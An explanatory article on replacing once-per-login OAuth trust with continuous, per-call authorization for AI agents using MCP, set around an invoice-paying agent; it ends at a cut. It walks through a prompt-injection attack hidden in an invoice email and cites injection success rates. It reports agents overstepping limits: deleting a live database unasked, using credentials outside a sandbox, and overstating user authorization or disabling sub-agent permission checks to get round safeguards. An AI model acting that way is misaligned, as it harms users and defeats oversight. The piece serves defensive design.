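# Continuous runtime trust for autonomous AI agents, compared with authentication once per session

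## What a login proves, and how agents use the access it gives

Continuous authorization means checking repeatedly, while work is under way, whether a person or program may continue to use a computer system. Most systems instead rely on session-level trust. They establish who is asking when a session starts, issue a credential, and accept it until it expires. This works tolerably for a person at a keyboard but less well for AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, memory and instructions, and choose their own next steps towards a goal. An agent may send hundreds of requests to outside services using a single login.

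Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, while authorization decides whether that party may do a particular thing. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, frames authorization as the question of whether this agent may take this action, for this person or organisation, at this time. Authentication covers only the identity of the requester. A login settles the rest for that moment, and everything afterwards relies on the assumption that the answer has not changed.

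### One OAuth login, step by step

Such logins usually use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without holding the user's password. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) set out the version in general use. A successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), was still a draft in September 2026. Under both, the program receives an access token. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, defines this token in the bearer-token volume of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* as "a string representing an access authorization issued to ...".

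Suppose Dana wants a bookkeeping app to copy invoices from her work mailbox. The app is the client. The mail service holds the messages, and its provider runs an authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens.

1. The app opens Dana's browser at the authorization server and passes along its client ID, the scope it wants (reading mail) and a scrambled version of a secret it has just generated. The authorization server now has a name for the app and a list of what the app is after.
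2. Dana types her password and confirms the login on her phone. The authorization server now has good evidence of who is at the keyboard at this minute.
3. A consent screen shows the scope, and Dana presses "Allow". The authorization server records that Dana lets this app read her mail. It records nothing about invoices, because a scope covers operations and resources and leaves out the purpose.
4. The browser returns to the app with a short-lived code. The app sends the code straight to the authorization server together with the original secret, which shows that the program finishing the login is the one that began it.
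5. The authorization server replies with an access token. In the sample reply on the tutorial page *Access Token Response*, the token lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token, a second credential that the app can later trade for a fresh access token.
6. The app sends its first request to the mail service, with the token in a header. The mail service never receives Dana's password. It checks that the token is genuine, unexpired, meant for this service and broad enough for the request, and then it returns the messages.

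Every later request repeats only step 6. Dana may have gone to lunch or moved to another department, and the developer may have rewritten the app overnight. These changes don't alter the token, so the mail service receives no sign of them. The refresh token can extend an hour's access to weeks with nobody at the keyboard.

How much the service could find out depends partly on the token's format. The companion page *Successful Response* explains that a simple token is a random string that the service looks up in a database, while a more advanced one contains all the necessary information. The service can check a self-contained token quickly because it doesn't have to contact another system. But if the authorization server revokes or changes the access, the service has no way to detect this until the token expires, unless a separate channel is built to report such changes. Anyone who holds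 a plain bearer token can use it, unless extra measures bind it to one sender.

This works reasonably well for an ordinary app, because its developer decided in advance that it would find attachments, copy them and stop. When Dana consents to the app, she more or less consents to that behaviour.

### The same login with an agent behind it

Under South's working definition, an agent acts on decisions that its model makes while running, whereas conventional software, such as the bookkeeping app, follows rules that someone wrote beforehand. The program around the model sends it an instruction, a list of available tools and the history so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which names an outside function and gives its arguments. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the history and runs the model again. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI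 Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that this loop repeats many times, with each result supplying context for the next step.

Dana's agent handles invoices. It can search and read her mail, look up suppliers in the company's directory, and use separate tools to draft and submit payments. Each morning she types "process today's invoices". On a day with fourteen invoices, the agent searches her mail once, then makes at least four calls per invoice to read the message, look up the supplier, draft the payment, and submit it. Dana has seen none of these calls, at least 57 in total, in advance.

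The model usually doesn't handle the token; the program around it attaches the token to each call the model chooses. The login therefore verifies the program and Dana, but the model, which took no part in the login, chooses how to use her access. Anything in the model's context (the mail, the supplier records, the results of earlier calls) can influence that choice. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in such material that the agent wrongly treats as instructions.

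Dana's consent is also vaguer than it was. South observes that clicking a button or completing a form is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants. If the user instead supplies a scanned invoice and says "deal with this", the agent has to work out what the user meant and how much authority they gave it. This leads to a question that Booth and colleagues leave open for their readers: how can anyone set "least privilege", the smallest access that will do the job, when nobody can fully predict which actions the job will need?

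### How MCP carries the calls

The leading way for agents to reach services such as mailboxes and payment systems is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Each service sits behind an MCP server, which publishes a list of its tools. The program that runs the agent contains an MCP client, which sends calls to the server. Developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

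South recounts that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) began without any authentication, and authorization is still optional in the current specification, *Authorization* (2026). That document covers servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates directly with the client takes its credentials from the local environment instead.

When a server requires authorization, the client goes through Dana's OAuth login with some additions. The client first calls the payments server without a token. The server answers with status code 401 and the address of a metadata document, and it should also include the scope the call requires. The client uses the metadata to find the right authorization server, then opens a browser, where Dana logs in and consents as before. The client must also name the exact MCP server it wants the token for, and a server must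 refuse any token that was not issued for it. This improves on using one credential for everything, because a token for the mail server doesn't work at the payments server.

From then on the client attaches the token to every request. If the token has expired, the server answers 401 again. If the token is valid but too narrow, the server should answer 403 and list the missing scopes. The client can then ask for a new token with more access, which the specification calls a step-up. It requests the scopes it asked for earlier as well as the ones it needs now, so that it keeps permissions that other operations depend on. If the agent starts the morning with permission to read supplier records and steps up at ten o'clock to correct one supplier's address, its token still covers changes to supplier records at eleven. The flow has no step for giving a scope back. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry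 body for open agent standards, presents the clarified rules on step-up and refresh tokens as support for long-running work, on the grounds that traditional OAuth deployments often assume short interactions. The rules do help with long-running work, but they also make the agent's access broader and longer-lived as the task goes on.

A recent change to MCP does not solve the problem of session-level trust. Until July 2026, a client opened a session with a handshake, received a session ID and sent that ID with every later call. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removed both the handshake and the session, so each request now stands alone. But the token has not changed, and a server that validates it 57 times confirms each time that Dana consented this morning. Only a new decision, not another check of her earlier one, could take account of what the agent has read since then.

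With sessions gone, a server that needs to remember something between calls issues an explicit handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate gives the example of a shopping basket, where one tool creates the basket and returns its ID, and another uses that ID to add an item. In the invoice case, the drafting tool returns a draft number and the agent submits that number. The protocol's maintainers like the pattern because the model can see the handle and reason about it. But an identifier tied to a payment now also passes through the model's context, so the payments server should check who may use it.

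The payments server can confirm that its caller's token is valid. It may also receive a client name and version, but the client fills these in itself. *AI Identity*, a 2026 review of standards for agent identity, finds that MCP leaves identity out of scope by design and so classes it as only a partial answer. South similarly complains that logs often make an agent's calls indistinguishable from the user's own. MCP's authorization also stops at the MCP server. That server needs another credential to call the company's finance system, and according to South, developers have mostly built that part themselves.

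Companies can make the initial login grant even more access. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that the Model Context Protocol blog announced as stable, lets an organisation assign MCP servers to its staff centrally. Users are connected to all of them at first login, without a separate OAuth approval for each. Dana therefore skips three consent screens, and one sign-in opens her mail, the supplier directory and the payment tools together.

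### Where a decision happens

To make access decisions more often than once per login, a system needs a policy decision point, which determines whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which consults it and then allows or blocks the request. South recommends keeping the two separate so that a security team can manage the rules in one place while developers work on the application.

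For example, when the invoice agent sends a request to submit draft 4471, the request first reaches the enforcement point, a gateway that the company has put in front of the payments server. The gateway holds the request, validates the token and looks up the draft, which is for €2,310 to a supplier named Harlow Paper. It then sends the decision point the relevant facts, which are Dana's authority, the client, the tool, the amount, the payee and the time, 10:42 on a Tuesday. The decision point compares them with the company's rules, which allow payments of up to €5,000 to suppliers already on file. It returns "permit", and the gateway forwards the request and writes a log entry. If it had returned "deny", the gateway would have blocked the request.

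Enforcing the €5,000 limit requires the lookup in the middle, because the request doesn't contain the amount. MCP now requires clients to put the tool's name in a request header, so that a gateway can route and authorize calls without opening the body. A gateway that reads only this header can enforce "this agent may submit payments" but not the €5,000 limit. A server can have selected arguments copied into headers too, but the argument here is a draft number, and the amount is stored in the payments system.

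NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by signaling enforcement points to open or close a connection. The document uses an airport to explain why the checkpoint's position matters. Passengers go through security once, and everyone in the boarding area is then treated as screened. NIST calls this area an "implicit trust zone", and the checkpoint can't apply further rules to people who have already passed it. If login is the only checkpoint, all 57 of the agent's calls take place inside the implicit trust zone. A gateway in front of each tool shrinks that zone to roughly one call.

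### Usage control: deciding before and during access

The idea of checking again after access has begun is more than twenty years old. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), complained that in classic access control a system checks once and then access "persists for some duration without any further checks". Their alternative, usage control or UCON, bases each decision on three kinds of test:

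- Authorizations compare attributes of the user and of the resource with a set of rules.
- Obligations are things the user must do, such as accepting terms.
- Conditions concern the surroundings, for instance the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

The system can run any of these tests before access (a "pre" decision) or during it (an "ongoing" decision). If an ongoing test fails, access ends immediately. In Park and Sandhu's example, a program keeps checking during use whether anyone has revoked the right.

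UCON also lets attributes change through use, whereas in older models only an administrator could change them. A prepaid balance, for example, falls as the customer spends it, and the next decision uses the lower figure. For the invoice agent, suppose that Dana's company sets a daily ceiling of €20,000. Let *r* be the amount that remains and *p* the payment the agent tries to submit. The rule permits the payment if *p* ≤ *r*, then subtracts *p* from *r*. After €18,400 of payments, *r* is €1,600, so the decision point refuses the €2,310 payment to Harlow Paper, which it would have allowed at nine o'clock with the same token.

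Park and Sandhu worked out which combinations of decision timing and attribute updates make sense, and arrived at sixteen basic models. They excluded models that decide only before access but update attributes during it, because there is little reason to update attributes that the system won't check until the next request. For the same reason, there is little point in tracking an agent's spending during a session if the system checks the total only at login.

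UCON does not say how long a "use" lasts when the user is an agent. A single tool call may finish in a second, which leaves little time for an ongoing check, while the task may run all morning. On the most practical reading, a builder wants both a fresh decision before each call, based on attributes that earlier calls have changed, and an ongoing decision about whether the task should continue. The attributes, including the remaining balance, must also be stored somewhere trusted, not in the agent's own memory. Park and Sandhu acknowledged the need for trusted storage but left it to implementers.

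Ongoing authorization has not been widely adopted. In 2004 Park and Sandhu described it as rarely implemented, and the open-source authorization library Casbin still offers the model only through an add-on, according to its documentation page *Usage Control (UCON)*. Part of the reason is that the model is hard to specify. The paper *Specifying a Usage Control System* lists concurrency among the difficulties. For example, if the invoice agent submits two payments of €1,000 at the same instant and both decisions read a balance of €1,600, both payments go through even though the balance covers only one.

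### What zero trust does and does not promise

The better-known predecessor is zero trust, a security approach developed in opposition to the corporate firewall. The firewall model gave machines broad access because they were inside the company network, so an intruder who got in could move around freely. NIST traces zero trust to work by the US Department of Defense and, in 2004, the Jericho Forum, a group that argued against relying on the network perimeter. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name.

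NIST's version has seven tenets. In brief:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs securing, and network location alone earns no trust.
3. Access is per session.
4. Policy is dynamic and can draw on behaviour and surroundings as well as identity.
5. The organisation monitors the state of its devices and software.
6. Authentication and authorization are dynamic, and the organisation enforces them strictly before allowing access.
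7. The organisation collects what information it can and uses it to improve its security.

NIST describes these as an ideal that a given organisation may not fully reach.

Tenet 3 of NIST SP 800-207 reads, "Access to individual enterprise resources is granted on a per-session basis." Trust is evaluated before access is granted, but NIST adds that this may mean only "sometime recently" and need not happen directly before the session or transaction. The tenet does rule out carrying access over automatically from one resource to another. People often cite the document as if it required a fresh check on every request. For example, The Art of Service's compliance reference, *NIST SP 800-207*, summarises tenet 3 as "Trust is evaluated at each request".

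Tenet 6 comes closer to continuous authorization: "Continual monitoring with possible reauthentication and reauthorization occurs throughout user transactions". Monitoring is continual, but reauthentication and reauthorization happen only when the organisation's own policy requires them. NIST's examples of triggers include elapsed time, a request for a new resource and anomalous activity, and it tells organisations to balance security against availability, usability and cost.

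Other parts of the document give the stricter reading some support. NIST's definition of zero trust refers to "least privilege per-request access decisions", and NIST warns against assuming that every request after a successful login is equally valid. The length of a "session" can also vary. In a later NIST guide, which the security vendor iboss quotes in *What is Zero Trust?*, a session may be a connection to one resource with one privilege, or even "a single operation (similar to an API call)". Per-session access is the same as per-call access if a session is one API call, but the two differ by 57 calls if a session is Dana's whole morning.

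Organisations can build zero trust systems. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) documents nineteen examples that NIST built with 24 collaborators, most of them technology vendors. But the term "zero trust" doesn't specify how often a product for agents makes access decisions. The buyer has to ask the supplier what counts as a session and which events during a session lead to a new decision.

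## Why one check at the start does not cover an agent's later actions

The token from Dana's login stays valid for its full lifetime, whatever happens to the work it is used for. Five things can go wrong in that time. They have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another, and a service that checks only the token can't tell them apart.

### Consent comes before the plan

When Dana presses "Allow", the agent hasn't read her mail yet, so there is no plan for her to approve. Suppose Harlow Paper's invoice turns out to be €300 too high. The agent might search old mail for the agreed price, pay in full, pay €300 less or leave the invoice alone. Dana's token allows all of these, although she would probably object to at least one.

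Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that planning steps, retrieved documents, results from earlier tools and hand-offs to other agents can come between a user's request and the action that reaches a service. They argue that a system should therefore make an authorization decision at each tool call, because the operation, target and arguments do not exist until then. The number of possible plans also grows with the number of tools. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers added to public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share of those tools change something instead of only reading it. NIST warns in *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, that agents with broad instructions may try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected.

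On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes a post about the incident by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Nobody told it to delete anything. To fix the mismatch, it used an API token to send a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. In nine seconds, the call deleted a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. Some customers then couldn't find bookings for people who had arrived to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

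Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. More usefully, Railway confirmed that a deletion through its API took effect immediately and permanently, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway has since recovered the data and given the API the same 48 hours.

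PocketOS's own agent made the deletion call with a working token, so another identity check just before the call would have passed. Nobody had stolen a credential or planted an instruction. Similar reports continue. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server, and Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of harm with no attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, and calculating a failure rate from its count would also require the number of runs that went well.

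### Injected text and the confused deputy

A prompt injection attacker never has to log in. At eleven o'clock, someone posing as Harlow Paper emails Dana an invoice for €2,310. In white text at the bottom, the sender claims that the supplier has a new bank account and that its record needs updating before payment.

1. The agent opens the message as part of its normal work, and the hidden text enters the model's context along with the invoice.
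2. The model treats the text as an instruction and calls the tool that edits supplier records. The agent's token allows this, because the agent stepped up at ten o'clock to correct another supplier's address.
3. The agent drafts and submits the payment. The gateway finds a valid token, an amount below €5,000 and a supplier already on file. It permits the call, and the money goes to the attacker.

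Every check returns the correct result. The token is genuine, Dana did consent, and Harlow Paper is a known supplier. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. The attacker has no access to the payments server, but uses Dana's access through the agent.

Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, not only as a weakness in the model. They point out that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which also contains text written by strangers. They argue that a decision about a tool call should consider where the content behind the call came from as well as whose authority the agent is using. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, begins its list of failure scenarios with a very similar invoice agent. That agent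 uses a shared technical account, which also makes it hard to establish afterwards who acted.

Developers now use system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, to publish figures on how often the models follow injected text. Several cards use a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads while coding, using tools or operating a computer. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Its figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

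| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol is listed at 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other. The two companies evidently ran different tests, so the table doesn't directly compare Opus 5 with Astra. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark.

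A single attempt succeeds against Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time. But an attempt may require no more than an email, and at that rate, one such attack put in front of 10,000 agents would succeed about 20 times. The benchmark uses attacks that Gray Swan selected, so a careless attacker would probably succeed less often, though one who can rehearse against the same model might succeed more often.

### Access that outlives its purpose

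The attack on the Harlow payment depended on a permission left over from the ten o'clock correction. This is stale authority, meaning access that continues after the reason for it has ended or the facts behind it have changed. It may do no harm by itself, but it increases what a later mistake or attack can do.

Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that an agent at PocketOS used a token intended for a limited function, but the token carried broad permissions across the company's Railway account. The intended limit was not built into the token, so Railway had no way to enforce it.

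Companies often give agents tokens that allow more access or last longer than the work requires, because it is convenient. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "over-permissioning" among its main threats, which means giving agents broad, permanent rights in case they need them. NIST adds that companies often give short-lived agents credentials that outlast them, and that people leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that reads files as part of its work may then find a token from a job that ended months ago.

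### The agent or its surroundings change

The login never covered the model inside the client program, and that model can change during a task. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has safety filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that older models answer the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A company that tested its agent on Fable 5.2 may therefore have another model choosing some of the steps under the same token. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also differ in how well they resist injection, at 5.5% and 2.0% in the table above.

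The Coalition for Secure AI describes an attack that replaces the approved model while the agent keeps its credentials. To defend against this, the coalition proposes tying the agent's identity to a signed record of its code and model, and checking that record whenever the agent does something critical.

The user's access can change too. In Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are triggering a rethink of enterprise identity*, Jacob Connell, an engineer at the security firm Quorum Cyber, asks what happens to an agent on an hours-long task if someone locks the underlying account or reduces its permissions. If Dana's employer suspended her at half past nine, her agent could keep using a self-contained token to pay invoices until the token expired.

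### A stolen token works for anyone

A thief who copies a plain bearer token can make calls without the agent. Agents add to this risk because, as NIST notes, they carry tokens across many networks and tools, and a token can leak at any of them.

The best-known recent case involved Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot, which many businesses have on their websites. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where companies store records about their clients. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders were inside its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens.

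The thieves began using the tokens by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves ran systematic queries against customers' Salesforce records, and Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reports that they took Amazon Web Services keys, Snowflake tokens and passwords. On 9 August they also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, according to the security vendor Wiz.

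Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August. Its public notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two products but didn't indicate that anyone had already stolen the tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out. The thieves were using working tokens that belonged to an app Salesforce's customers had approved, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce, and Google found that they hadn't.

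Although Drift is an AI product, this was an ordinary credential theft, and the chatbot's model played no part in it. Tying each token to one sender would have hindered the Drift thieves, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the rightful holder of the token made the call.

### How many calls a failure exposes

A simple formula gives the scale of the problem. Let *r* be the rate at which calls arrive and *T* the time for which the credential stays valid after something goes wrong. The number of calls exposed is

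*N* = *r* × *T*

Suppose an agent makes 400 calls an hour on a 60-minute token. At that rate, it would finish Dana's 57 calls in under nine minutes. If something goes wrong at minute 6, the token has 54 minutes, or 0.9 hours, left, so *N* = 400 × 0.9 = 360 calls.

With a 5-minute token, the worst case is a failure just after the server issues a new one. Then *T* is 5 minutes and *N* is 400 × 5/60, or about 33 calls. A failure at minute 6 would leave only 4 minutes on the second token, or about 27 calls. Shortening the token's lifetime removes more than nine-tenths of the exposure.

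But this assumes that the failure ends when the token expires. A working agent renews its token, so the outcome depends on what the authorization server checks at renewal. If it checks only identity, an injected agent passes, because it is still the registered client and Dana still has an account. Between minute 6 and the end of the hour, the agent renews ten times, and all 360 calls go through as before. The table compares the exposure by minute 60, assuming a thief would make calls at the same rate as the agent.

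| What goes wrong at minute 6 | 60-minute token | 5-minute token, with identity checked at renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the access token | 360 | At most 33 |
| A thief also copies a refresh token that works for any holder | 360 | 360 |
| The employer locks Dana's account | 360 | At most 33 |
| Injected text redirects the agent | 360 | 360 |

*T* therefore runs until the first check that can detect the failure, or until somebody notices and revokes the access. The Drift thieves had refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so they could keep their access after any single token expired. At 400 calls an hour, the 12 days (288 hours) from 8 August to the revocation on 20 August would allow 115,200 calls.

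The formula's main weakness is that it counts all calls equally. At 400 calls an hour, an agent makes one call every nine seconds, and PocketOS lost its database in one nine-second call. Expiry could have prevented that only if the token had already expired. A limit of 33 calls is much less reassuring when the calls are payments than when they are mailbox searches.

### Does zero trust already require this?

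Security architects sometimes object that none of this is new, and they are right about the principle. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that every principle in their review is well established, including complete mediation, the rule that a system should check every access at the point of use. The Coalition for Secure AI also takes zero trust to mean that a system re-establishes trust in a highly autonomous agent continuously, rather than granting it once per session. NIST's zero trust document is looser, since one of its tenets is that access is granted per session.

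NIST observes that zero trust systems are increasingly common, but that principles such as granting access only when it is needed are not in operation everywhere. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agent platforms that authenticate only at the entrance and then accept the same token across many services. It also reports inconsistent expiry checks and tools that share one token with broad permissions. Red Hat sells a platform for running such systems and gives no count of how many have these faults, so its description illustrates what can go wrong but is weak evidence of how common the faults are.

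Even a strict zero trust system could fail to stop the Harlow payment, because the token, the user and the device would all pass if a gateway verified them on every call. Checking more often helps only if the check covers something that has changed. In this case, that was the supplier's bank account, which changed an hour after the agent's last legitimate edit.

### Are narrow permissions and short tokens enough?

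Narrow permissions prevent a lot of damage. Without the leftover right to edit supplier records, the injected agent couldn't have redirected the payment in that way. If PocketOS's token had allowed only its intended function, the database would have survived. For an agent that answers questions from public documents, a company may need little else. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends narrow, short-lived accounts with registration and basic logging for such agents, and reserves continuous evaluation for those that combine high capability with high risk, such as agents that handle money.

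Some agents need a dangerous permission to do their job. An invoice agent has to submit payments, so its scope can't be narrowed to exclude them. Harmless permissions can also combine into a harmful one. The coalition gives the example of a support agent that can read customer records, search a knowledge base and send email. The agent chains these tools to send sensitive records outside the company, even though each call is within its scope. Surapani and colleagues name limits on this kind of accumulation and enforcement while the agent is running as the two main unsolved problems in the field.

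An agent also doesn't always stay within the permissions its owner gave it. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or using an abandoned credential it finds. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's tests of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files placed outside its sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The tests show that current models sometimes use access that nobody gave them, but the rates don't carry over to everyday work because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose and most of the tasks had no solution inside it.

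A stronger version of the objection proposes a new token for every action. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don't care* argues that an agent should receive a token scoped exactly to the action it needs, and that the authorization should end when the task is done. The article promotes a product from Curity, which sells access-control software. The idea is reasonable, but the system must decide whether to issue each token, which makes it a form of continuous authorization. It has the same weakness if that decision considers only who is asking.

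### Will better models remove the need?

This objection has the best evidence, because resistance to injection has improved quickly. In November 2025, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By July 2026, the success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0% within 15 attempts on the newer benchmark. OpenAI reports that in its own automated tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra.

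Attack success rates vary with the setting. In February 2026, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer who saw only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of computer use.

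Much of the progress in securing web browsing has also come from protection added to the model. Safeguards cut the share of successful attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, VentureBeat reported in its coverage of the May system card. In July, attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. These excellent results support using runtime safeguards alongside a good model. OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved, The Decoder also reported.

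An agent can also cause harm when no one has injected instructions. OpenAI tested its models for this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol. The tests were deliberately hard, but every task had a safe solution, and 4.3% is still a high rate for a system that pays suppliers.

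Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show that a model can be more robust in one way and less robust in another. It set the company's record for resisting prompt injection, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In internal use, Anthropic caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it also launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, and they served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own. The payments server in Dana's case therefore needs to check what she authorized against a record that the agent can't edit, rather than rely on the agent's account.

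A better model might have saved the PocketOS database and would make the Harlow attack much less likely to work. But it can't cancel a suspended employee's token, and it wouldn't have stopped the Drift thieves, who queried Salesforce themselves.

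## Deciding which changes call for a fresh check

Before writing any rules, a builder has to settle when the system makes a new decision and which changes, such as Harlow Paper's new bank account, that decision must cover.

### Four schedules that all count as "continuous"

A system can reassess whether to trust an agent at every call, at fixed intervals, when a particular event occurs, or when the task moves to a new phase. All four are continuous compared with a single login, but they catch different failures.

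| When the system decides again | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At every call | A wrong payee, an excessive amount, a used-up daily ceiling | Harm spread over several acceptable calls; changes that come after the check but before the effect |
| At fixed intervals | Slow changes that nobody reported, such as a forgotten locked account | Anything that starts and finishes between two checks |
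| On an event | A suspended employee, a lowered limit, an edited supplier record | Events that nobody detects or passes on |
| At a change of phase | Access left over from a finished step; the move from drafting to paying | Trouble inside a phase |

A check at every call has the most detail, since the amount and the payee are set by then, but it may evaluate each step in isolation. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two writes that each change a permitted field but together break a rule about keeping duties or data separate. In Dana's company, the agent might add a new supplier and then pay it, even though the rules require different people to do each. The check would need a record of earlier calls to catch this.

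Some work also continues after the call that started it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) mentions sub-agents that keep running after the main agent has changed its plan, stored results that outlive access to their source, and retries of operations whose outcome is unknown. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order passes its check and waits in a queue, but whose limit falls before the order reaches the market. Shajari proposes putting a version number on the agent's authority so that the last component in the chain can refuse an order approved under an old version.

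Event checks suit the Harlow case best. NIST lists modification of a resource among its triggers for reauthorization, and an edit to a supplier's bank details is such a modification. Shajari also cites a case from OWASP, a software security foundation, in which a procurement agent gets approval for a purchase, the user's spending limit drops, and the agent completes the purchase on the old token. An event check would catch this if the system holding the spending limit reported the change. Interval checks are crude, but they are a useful backstop because they don't depend on such reports.

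The best measurements concern changes of phase. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents. In one task, the agent adds a timeout setting to one source file and then carries the setting into a second. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, the monitor applies a rule written in advance and grants temporary access. Once the test passes, the monitor revokes that access.

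Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both finished the task in all ten runs, so withdrawing access did not prevent any task from being completed in this comparison. When the agent later tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six scripted cases where the late action was a write, PORTICO blocked every write and the other version allowed them all. The difference in blocking follows almost directly from the design, so the task completion result is more useful.

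On a broader set of coding tasks, however, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of allowed tools. Santos-Grueiro attributes the shortfall to overly narrow permissions, missing options for requesting more, overcautious blocking and model instability. Without any temporary permissions, the success rate fell to 21%. The main tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, so a stronger agent might cope better with the restrictions.

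PORTICO's monitor, rather than the agent, determines when a phase has ended. It discards any claim from the agent that the tests passed, the phase changed or a person approved something.

In the MCP step-up described earlier, by contrast, the client keeps each permission it gains. *CreepScope* (2026) calls this pattern "monotonic on-demand" and compares it with full access, a fixed scope for the whole task, and a lease for each step. Suppose a task has four steps and each needs one new permission. A fixed scope leaves four permissions open at every step, which makes 16 when summed over the four steps. The same sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 for monotonic access and 4 for step leases.

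### A fixed ceiling and a list of permitted changes

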